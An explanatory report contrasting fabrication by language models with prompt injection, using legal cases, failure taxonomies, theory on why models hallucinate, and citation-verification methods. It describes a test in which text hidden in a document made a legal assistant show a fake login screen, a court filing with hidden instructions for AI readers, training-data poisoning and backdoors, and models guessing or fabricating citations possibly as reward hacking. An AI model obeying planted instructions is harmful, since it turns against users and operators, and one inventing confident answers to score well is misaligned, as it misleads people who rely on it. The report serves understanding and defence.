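# Reliability failures and security failures in deployed language models, and the controls each requires

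## What separates a reliability failure from a security failure?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large collections of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies use these models to build assistants that answer customers, search case law, summarise e-mail or carry out tasks in other software. A *reliability failure* in such a product is a wrong or harmful output or action that arises in ordinary use, with no adversary causing it. A *security failure* is one that an adversary deliberately causes.

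The best-known reliability failure is fabrication, which most of the literature calls "hallucination". The model produces a statement or reference that has no basis in fact or in its sources. The best-known security failure is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in the model's input to make it act against the wishes of the user or the operator (the organisation that runs the product).

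### An invented case and a hidden instruction

Lawyers now use assistants that answer questions about documents and cite their sources. Suppose that such an assistant cites a court case that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a New York federal court, a lawyer relied in 2023 on "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.", a supposed 2018 federal appeals court decision that a model had made up. The judge attached the text to the sanctions order as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that the two main legal databases then loaded the fake opinion as if it were real, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed it within days.

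Giving the assistant real documents to read does not eliminate these errors. In *United States v. Farris*, which another appeals court decided in 2026, a lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, and generate first drafts of the briefs. The principal brief contained inaccurate quotations and misrepresented earlier rulings, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. These errors occurred without any tampering. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, put the error rate of legal research tools of this type at 17% to 33%. A database of court decisions about filings with such errors, kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, held 1,058 American decisions at the start of June 2026. By 10 October, it held 1,492, and 2,184 worldwide, according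 to Vaquill (2026).

An assistant can also obey an instruction hidden in a document. In December 2025, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor tested Vincent, the assistant in the legal research platform vLex. They hid text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, the answer contained the researchers' web address, and a fake vLex login screen appeared over the chat window. A password typed there would have gone to the attacker. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) adds that vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

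A Connecticut judge distinguished the two kinds of failure in August 2026, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. The plaintiff had put tiny white text into court filings, telling any AI system that read them to agree with the plaintiff. The text had no effect because the court ran no AI on filings. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the ruling at length. The judge wrote of invented cases, "That danger looks at what comes out of the machine." The plaintiff had instead corrupted what goes in. Connecticut already had a rule requiring people to verify AI output before filing it, but the judge observed that such a rule does not cover someone who manipulates the input.

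### Inside a deployed assistant

Both failures make more sense once the parts of such a product are in view. At the centre sits the model, which takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, in *The Price of Intelligence*, an article in the magazine *ACM Queue*, describe what the model has learned as a probability distribution over whole sequences, built up as a product of these single steps:

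P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this process accounts for whether the resulting sentence is true. The learned distribution is also a lossy summary of the training text, because typical models have billions of parameters but train on trillions of tokens, so they cannot memorise everything. Most products also draw tokens at random from the distribution instead of always taking the most probable one. This makes the answers more varied, but it also means that a model may recall a fact correctly 99 times and get it wrong the hundredth.

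After this first training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, which turns it from a program that continues text into an assistant. This changes the probabilities it assigns to tokens, but the model still generates text one token at a time.

A deployed language model receives its input as a single sequence. This usually opens with the operator's standing instructions ("answer only from the documents supplied, and cite them"), followed by the user's request and any text the product has fetched. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, describes the sequence as one undifferentiated stream of tokens, with no enforced boundary between trusted instructions and the data to be analysed. The model has learned from examples which parts to treat as instructions and which as data, and it can get this wrong.

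Retrieval means fetching documents or records and placing them in the input before the model answers. It gives the model something besides its training to base its answer on. It also brings in untrusted content, meaning any text that someone other than the operator or the user may have written. In a legal assistant, this includes the other side's filings, witness statements, and expert reports.

Many products then let the model act. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, e-mail or a database. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2025 Microsoft white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists the abilities that most agents have in some combination: autonomy, observing and changing an environment, keeping a memory, and working with other agents. But a product's output can have effects even if the product isn't an agent. Vincent's answer did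 damage because the chat window rendered the text as a working web element instead of just displaying it.

### The 2019 taxonomy

The idea of sorting machine-learning failures by whether an adversary caused them predates all of these products. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) is a joint catalogue written for Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. It defines an intentional failure as one caused by an active adversary trying to subvert the system, whether to get a wrong result, infer its private training data or steal the underlying algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

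Their list of eleven intentional failures includes the perturbation attack, in which adding a little noise to an X-ray image changes the system's reading from normal to abnormal. Another is poisoning, in which the attacker contaminates the training data. In one experiment, malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by 75% for half of the patients. In model stealing, the attacker rebuilds a model by querying it. Researchers copied a credit-risk model this way in ten minutes with 1,150 queries.

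The unintentional list has six entries, and one shows why the word "formally" is needed. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, which is correct behavior by the terms of its reward. Other entries cover a system that learned to avoid lava in a simulation and failed when the testers moved the lava slightly, and image classifiers whose accuracy drops in fog.

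Stop signs appear on both the list of intentional failures and the list of unintentional ones. In the intentional example, researchers built a street-sign classifier with a hidden flaw that made it read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign had a particular sticker on it. In the unintentional example, the wind has knocked down a stop sign, and nobody tested the system for that. A car could drive through the junction in either case, but inspecting signs for stickers wouldn't prevent the second failure.

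Siva Kumar and colleagues found that seven of the eleven attacks in the catalogue do not break the traditional technical notion of access or authorisation. In those seven, the attacker sends a query just as a legitimate user would, with no special privileges, and only the content is malicious. The other four involve a malicious supplier, a tampered model download, a planted backdoor or an ordinary software exploit. Prompt injection fits the pattern of the seven. The Connecticut plaintiff, for example, was allowed to file documents electronically and lost that right only afterwards, as the sanction.

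Still, the taxonomy predates deployed chat models and includes neither fabrication nor prompt injection. Its unintentional failures come mostly from game-playing agents and image recognition, and an invented court case fits the definition only loosely. "Formally correct" applies, because the text is a well-formed continuation, but "completely unsafe" is a strange description of a bad citation. Its intentional failures mostly involve an attacker who queries the system, whereas in the Vincent case the query came from the victim.

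### Three places to draw the line

Siva Kumar and colleagues sorted failures by cause, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) does the same for current systems. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as remaining resilient against intentional attacks. By these definitions, the invented *Varghese* case is a safety failure, which this report calls a reliability failure, and the hijacking of Vincent is a security failure.

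Another way is by the property that the system loses. Fabrication costs the system truth, or at least support for what it states. Prompt injection costs it something else, namely the rule about who has authority over it. The Connecticut judge described the technique in roughly these terms: the filer smuggles in a command so that the system takes it for the operator's. Bryan and colleagues sort by property as well. They call a failure a security failure if it results in a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a safety failure if it affects the responsible use of AI, typically by harming users or society. Hallucinations fall under safety in their table, and indirect prompt injection, the sort that arrives in outside content, under security. But so do "incorrect permissions" and "excessive agency", and neither of those needs an attacker. An agent with too much access can delete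 the wrong records on an ordinary Tuesday. (Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven further failure modes in June 2026.)

The remaining way to classify failures is by symptom, meaning what appears on the screen. Incident reports start with the symptom, and for some purposes that is enough. Lexis, a legal database, plans to label suspect citations as a fictional citation, a fictional case name on a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, or a fictional holding. A judge reading a brief needs to know which of these applies and can look into the cause later.

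Classifying the two cases from the legal assistant by cause or by property gives the same result, but their symptoms do not separate them cleanly. The *Farris* brief contained quotations that the sources did not support, and Vincent returned a "quotation" that no witness had spoken. A user who saw only the text of the two answers could take both for fabrication.

Classifying by cause and classifying by property also give different results in other cases, such as one described by Russinovich and colleagues. A customer-service model receives an internal price list, a customer's purchase history and an e-mail from the customer, and has to write a reply offering a discount. The model interprets this material as an implicit instruction to include the whole price list, and sends it. Russinovich and colleagues count this as an injection without malice. It is a security failure by property, because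 confidential information has leaked, but a reliability failure by cause, because there is no adversary.

| Line drawn by | Invented court case | Hidden instruction obeyed | Price list sent to a customer, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reliability | Security | Reliability |
| Property lost | Reliability (truth) | Security (authority) | Security (confidentiality) |
| Symptom | False text in an answer | May also look like false text | Disclosure of private data |

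Drawing the line by cause is difficult because nobody can tell intent from an output alone. The Connecticut plaintiff first explained the hidden text as a citizen's audit of the court's AI systems and later messages as a joke, and the judge had to hold a hearing before deciding that the explanation was not credible. Motive matters less for the definition than for a sanction, because someone who plants an instruction to take over another person's system is an adversary of that system even if they meant it as a joke. An investigator has to establish whether anybody planted the instruction. For some failures even that is hard to determine, and they need separate discussion.

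### The case for treating them as one problem

Some researchers see little value in the separation. Russinovich and colleagues treat fabrication, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs by which a user gets a model to break its maker's rules) as three risks inherent in one technology. Fabrication occurs because output is sampled from an imperfect statistical model of language. Injection occurs because models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Training can teach a model to respect such a boundary, but only as well as a probabilistic system generalises from examples. Some of the gradual persuasion used in jailbreaks also works on people, and since the model's basic task is to continue text as a human would, Russinovich and colleagues consider the system to be behaving correctly when such persuasion succeeds. They conclude that no simple fix exists and that designers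 should assume all three will sometimes happen. They recommend managing models the way organisations have always managed people, who also make mistakes and fall for tricks.

The article itself contains a fabricated citation. In the passage on defending against prompt injection, a reference supporting a claim about data classification links to an astrophysics paper. A note beside the reference explains that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented it.

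They are right about the common origin. They call the problems inherent in the present generation of models, and likely in language models as such, "especially for hallucination and jailbreaks", which leaves some room for a future architecture that keeps instructions and data apart. But problems with a common origin can need different remedies, and the remedies they recommend for fabrication and indirect injection don't overlap. Against fabrication they recommend checking claims against reliable sources, correcting errors afterwards, better retrieval and combining several models. Against indirect injection they recommend training on marked-up input, system prompts that declare content passive, guardrails on input and output, and access controls on sensitive data.

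Some surveys of security research classify fabrication as a security problem. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes it because it can arise from noisy, incomplete or contaminated training data, and the survey treats the quality of that data as a security matter. This classification makes sense when someone contaminated the data deliberately. The survey mentions attacks in which poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training tokens degraded the output of medical models. A false dosage caused by such an attack is a security failure, even though it looks exactly like a fabrication. But data can also be noisy or incomplete without an attacker, and if every resulting error is called a security risk, the term no longer separates those errors from the ones an attacker caused.

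Other surveys don't separate the two consistently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe hallucination as mainly a reliability issue because it involves no active attacker, but also list it as a safety threat alongside poisoning and jailbreaks. Much of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. Lin and colleagues use the word only for accidents, and note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also applies it to malicious use.

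### Who chooses the input

The practical reason for keeping the two apart has to do with where inputs come from. Let f(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x, and let p(x) be the share of ordinary use that x makes up. The failure rate that users experience is an average:

ordinary failure rate = Σ p(x) · f(x)

An attacker does not draw from p. The attacker looks for one input that works, among the set A of inputs that he or she is able to place in front of the system:

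attacked failure rate = the largest f(x) for any x in A

Suppose that an assistant handles every document correctly except for one in ten thousand, on which it always fails. Ordinary users will see an error rate of 0.01%, but an attacker who has found the bad document can send it repeatedly and succeed every time. Finding it takes effort, and a well-designed product may prevent attackers from reaching it, so 100% is an upper bound on their success rate. Still, the ordinary error rate can't be used to estimate this risk. That rate also changes when the users change, say from lawyers asking about famous precedents to lawyers asking about obscure ones.

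The same difference decides whether a control works. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If the only danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes it again, and if the numbers differ, he knows something has garbled the text. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters messages on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match the altered message. Alice then needs an authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve does not have.

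Checking an assistant's citations against their sources works like the checksum. It would have caught *Varghese*, because no such case exists. But the false witness quotation in Vincent's answer would presumably have passed the same check, because the attacker had written it into the uploaded document.

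## Why do models invent facts and citations when nobody is attacking them?

Language models rarely misspell a word or name the wrong capital for a country, but they often get an obscure person's birthday wrong, and they state the wrong date just as fluently. The same token-by-token process produces all of these answers, so its lack of a truth check can't fully explain why models get some facts right and invent others.

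Most later work on this question responds to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper makes one argument about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and another about how developers grade models afterwards. In its opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

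### A floor under the error rate

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that writes only valid statements has in effect rejected all the invalid ones. Mistakes in judging therefore lead to mistakes in writing, and they calculate how many.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. "I don't know" belongs to V. Assume that the training text contains no falsehoods at all, which is generous, since real training text has plenty. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are random members of E. Any language model can take this test as it stands. Its answer counts as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and as "invalid" otherwise. The theorem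 is:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, err_iiv is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their share of the training text.

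The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. First, it can rate a false statement above 1/|E|. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test. Second, the model can rate valid statements too low. If these make up 10% of the training text, they make up 5% of the test. A model with a small δ then also puts about 10% of its probability on low-rated statements. Valid statements can account for very little of this, since there are only |V| of them and each low-rated one receives at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 10% must therefore go to false statements.

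For birthdays, both subtracted terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%. For yes-or-no questions, the ratio is so large that the inequality gives no useful bound, and the paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice. The other term, δ, is small because the first stage of training adjusts the model to give the training text as high a probability as possible. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the high-rated statements up or down together would improve the fit, so training would push the model to make that change.

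A model that always writes "I don't know" never errs, but it fits its training text very poorly and its δ is very large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are unavoidable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines all others, for example, would never fabricate anything.

### Facts that appear only once

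The height of the floor depends on how hard the judging is. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling that it has never seen. Birthdays follow none. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound, which for birthdays reads:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.

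Suppose that the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and that 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. The term 2/364 subtracts about half a percentage point, and the term with N, which allows for chance in the sample, subtracts 1.5 points. If δ is close to zero, the base model will be wrong on at least 18% of birthday questions, provided that the questions cover the same mix of people as the training data. With only a million statements, the allowance for chance grows to almost 12 points and the lower bound drops below 8%. In the paper's shorthand, a singleton rate of 20% means an error rate of at least 20%. The paper also proves that some calibrated algorithm can achieve roughly that error rate, so for large N the lower bound is close to the best achievable.

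Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they help estimate how much the data leaves out. Alan Turing worked out that the share of observations that occur only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. A corpus full of people mentioned once therefore probably omits many others. A calibrated base model still produces a date for those people, because text about people usually gives one.

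According to Kalai and colleagues, an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship. But nobody can directly measure the missing facts or the miscalibration in a commercial model. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the earlier 2024 result, notes that both must be estimated indirectly.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Training a base model to be an assistant removes many errors, including common misconceptions, but the assistant still guesses confidently. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks developers use to compare and select models. Let q be the probability that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, then answering earns q points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" even when q is 1%.

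"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing fabrications might score 5 or 6.

The effect appears in the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini.

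The proposed remedy is to penalise mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so guessing pays only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2.)

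| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Average score when 60% sure | Average score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With the 3-point penalty applied to the original SimpleQA answers, GPT-5-mini scores −0.46 points per question and o4-mini scores −2.10. Both scores are lower than a program would get by always abstaining.

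Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score changes how useful a safeguard appears. They had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered every model's plain accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. But it raised every model's score under a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looks only at accuracy therefore has a reason to omit the safeguard. The experiment didn't test whether new scoring rules would change how developers train their next models. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so stating the penalty did not stop them from answering too often.

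Human ratings are another incentive besides benchmarks. Developers train models on these ratings, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

### Incentives or architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, must always produce a next token and has no internal representation of what it knows. Where the training data is thin, it fills the gap with whatever keeps the text coherent. On their account, better benchmarks could change only the style of the output. In their experiments, an external program stopped false answers by checking each claim against a structured database and forcing the model to abstain if the check failed.

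A transformer has to write something, but it can write "I don't know", and GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The success of an external checker doesn't rule out other methods. Experiments can test the remaining claim, that models have no internal signal to act on.

A more mathematical objection is that fabrication is inevitable for any model. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) number all possible models and all possible inputs, then define the "true" answer to each input as something other than what the model with the same number outputs, so every model is wrong on at least one input. Because the true answers are chosen to make the models wrong, the theorem doesn't show how often models are wrong on questions that people ask. It also counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't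 know". *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web summary of its paper, argues instead that accuracy will never reach 100% but fabrication is avoidable because a model can abstain.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that abstaining helps but argues that the task still fails, because the model's picture of the world remains incomplete. For example, a lawyer who gets "I don't know" avoids filing a fake precedent but still needs a real one.

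### What happens inside when a model answers instead of abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal signal that Ackermann and Emanuilov say does not exist. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions that each included some the model cannot answer. The unanswerable questions were general questions with no definite answer in the first set, questions about a passage that lacks the answer in the second, and multi-step questions with one supporting document removed in the third.

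Before a model writes its first token, it computes a raw score for every token that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score among tokens that open an abstention (such as "Unsure") from the highest score among all other tokens. If this margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

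The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

To find which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each attention head (which moves information between positions in the text) and each MLP sublayer (which processes information at one position). They tuned all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to switch everything on and, in a separate run, everything off. The parts that resisted this pressure belong to what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, which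 made up a median of 5.2% of the parts examined.

The parts of the circuit that promote answering sit mostly in earlier layers. The push towards an answer builds over about the first 80% of the network, whether or not the model ends up answering. The parts that promote abstaining act late, and often too weakly to reverse that push. Amplifying them up to threefold cut wrongful answering from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstaining from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold amplification left some wrongful answers. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold, by contrast, nearly eliminated wrongful abstaining.

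When the researchers removed the parts that promote answering, the models answered more often. This result doesn't fit a simple contest between parts that promote answering and parts that suppress it. The removed parts apparently also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because that separation collapsed without them.

This is good evidence against the claim that a transformer has nothing to act on. It is consistent with the idea that training rewards guessing but can't confirm it, because Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the training. They also restrict their findings to unanswerable questions, whereas a lawyer's question about airline liability usually has an answer. The invented case also tends to appear in the middle of the response, long after the first token.

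### Form without fact in a citation

An American case citation gives two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated law report, a page, a court and a year. This format appears so often in training text that a model learns it thoroughly, but the details in each citation are arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the year *The Shining* came out, 1977, as an example of a fact that follows from no rule and that a model can only learn through repetition. A model can therefore fill in every field of a citation plausibly without having learned the correct details, so correct formatting is no evidence that the source exists.

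The singleton result explains less about invented citations than one might expect. People mention published works repeatedly, in reference lists, on personal web pages and in CVs, so Kalai and colleagues would expect few singletons among them. They suggest that poor models may be the cause instead, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is a reasonable guess, but it means their most precise theorem doesn't cover one of the most prominent kinds of fabrication.

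Training incentives may contribute to fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models at different stages of training on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models with further training but not in base models, and the effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect. A scoring program trained only on the surface features of citations gave the higher score to the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

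Naboulsi also predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not. A simpler explanation is that further training teaches models to follow instructions, so they supply citations on request whether or not they have real ones. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven", because settling it would require changing the reward during training.

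Errors in citations come in three kinds, and a check that catches one can miss another.

- **The work does not exist.** *Varghese*, the invented airline case, is an example. A search for the case finds nothing, or finds an unrelated case at the same page.
- **The work exists but the details are wrong.** Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, a real document from 2001. They got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and only one chatbot named the right university. The boundary with an invented work can be thin. Naboulsi counts a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one.
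- **The work exists but does not say what the model claims.** The *Farris* brief, which misrepresented earlier rulings, belongs here. Looking up the citation will not reveal the problem, because someone has to read the source.

A model may misdescribe a source because it learned the name of a case but not its content and fills in a typical holding, or because it has the full text in its input and misreads it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates errors of factuality, which conflict with the world, from errors of faithfulness, which depart from the input or the instructions. An answer can be true and still lack support. In the survey's example, a model names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may be correct but isn't in the source. Retrieval gives the model real works to cite,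 but as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* observes, even with perfect retrieval the model can misread the text, or the text can conflict with what the model learned in training.

### How an early error carries forward

Because a model's own output becomes part of its input, an invented case affects the rest of the conversation. Documents in the training text that cite a case usually go on treating it as real, so the most probable continuation summarises the case, quotes it and builds on it. If the user then asks whether the case is genuine, the model bases its answer on a conversation that already relies on it.

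Researchers call this snowballing, and Kalai and colleagues list it with exposure bias among the causes identified in earlier work. Exposure bias means that a model trains mostly on human-written text but in use has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues took their measurements before the model generated its first token, partly so that the results would not depend on what it had already written.

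Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each statement had an independent 1% chance of being false, an answer with fifty statements would contain at least one error about 40% of the time. In a real conversation, errors aren't independent because later statements build on earlier ones, so one false case can lead to a false quotation and a false line of reasoning. A new conversation starts without the false case unless the user pastes it in or the product loads it from saved memory.

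## How are fabrications detected and counted?

An invented work is the easiest of the three kinds of citation error to detect, because a program can search for it. Checking what a real work says takes more effort, and checking a statement without a citation takes the most, because the checker has to find the evidence first.

### Looking up a reference

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes CiteVerifier, a program that checks references in bulk. It splits each reference into author, title, year and venue, then searches for the title in its cache of earlier results, then in two bibliographic databases, and finally on the open web. If every search fails, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the program repeats the searches.

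Such a program has to tolerate typing and scanning errors, so it scores how closely the title resembles the nearest one it can find. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, use the formula

similarity = 1 − d / L

where d is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. Both teams set the threshold at 0.9. A 60-character title therefore passes with five wrong characters and fails with seven.

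Most of the references that these programs flag are not fabrications. CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in 56,381 conference papers, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand. They found that 1,301 were real academic works, 490 were websites, software repositories and similar sources, 136 had wrong details, and 603 were untraceable. Sakai and colleagues checked 2,950 papers with at least one flagged reference and confirmed a fabrication in 295. Papers with more flags were more likely to contain a fabrication, because scanning errors rarely affect several references at once. Fabrications appeared in 5% of papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more.

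A title search misses citations that give a real title with invented authors, and real works that the answer misdescribes. Dubious entries also get into the databases, as *Varghese* briefly did. Xu and colleagues found a reference to a 2018 article on tampered hardware that the named journal never published. Google Scholar lists it only because other papers cite it. Xu and colleagues suspect that it may be an internal or restricted document, which shows how hard it is to prove that a work never existed.

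Asking a language model to judge the reference is a poor substitute. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references each, half valid and half invalid, and the models classified 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers enabled web search through a third-party platform but warn that this may not have activated the vendors' full search tools. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on a model's memory to verify references than against using a model with a working search tool.

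### Checking an answer claim by claim

To check content, a verifier usually splits an answer into single claims. "The court dismissed the 2018 appeal because the time limit had passed" makes at least three claims, about the year, the outcome and the reason. An older method called SAFE writes a search query for each claim, collects short excerpts from Google results over five rounds, and has a model decide whether the excerpts support the claim. The excerpts may leave out a table or footnote that contains the decisive passage. SAFE can then reject a true claim, or accept a false one because an excerpt is ambiguous.

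Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a verifier that opens the sources. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a reference.
2. A second component searches for the cited source and related evidence, for up to five rounds, and stops early if it has enough.
3. The program downloads web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
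4. A model decides separately whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the content. If either check fails, the claim counts as fabricated.

One of their examples shows why the second check is needed. A model cited SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with a correct reference but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time.

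To test the verifier, two postgraduates independently judged more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took them around ten hours. The verifier agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgments, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. If all the verifier's content errors went in the same direction, they could shift a measured fabrication rate by about 12 percentage points. The test covered only questions about research papers, so it doesn't establish how well the verifier works on court decisions.

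The benchmark that Fan and colleagues built around this verifier has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. To limit the cost, the researchers scored 100 conversations for each of the first three topics and sampled up to five claims per answer. They judged each programming answer as a whole, because a function that looks invented in isolation may be defined elsewhere in the answer.

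Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest fabrication rate, averaging 30.2% across the four topics. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower rate without search, at 53.8%, but search only reduced it to 38.2%. These models date from late 2025, so the figures don't describe the models of December 2026.

The separate checks are more informative than the averages. On research questions, they gave these failure rates:

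| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

An operator who only looked up the references would find that GPT-5.2-thinking with search failed about 6% of the time, but the sources did not support over half of its claims. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to PDFs, which the models could find but not open.

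Their method also has limitations. It skips claims without references, so a model could in principle lower its measured rate by citing sources only where it is sure of them. The instruction to cite every factual claim reduces this problem only to the extent that models follow it. A supported claim can also be false, because the source itself can be wrong.

### Comparing several answers

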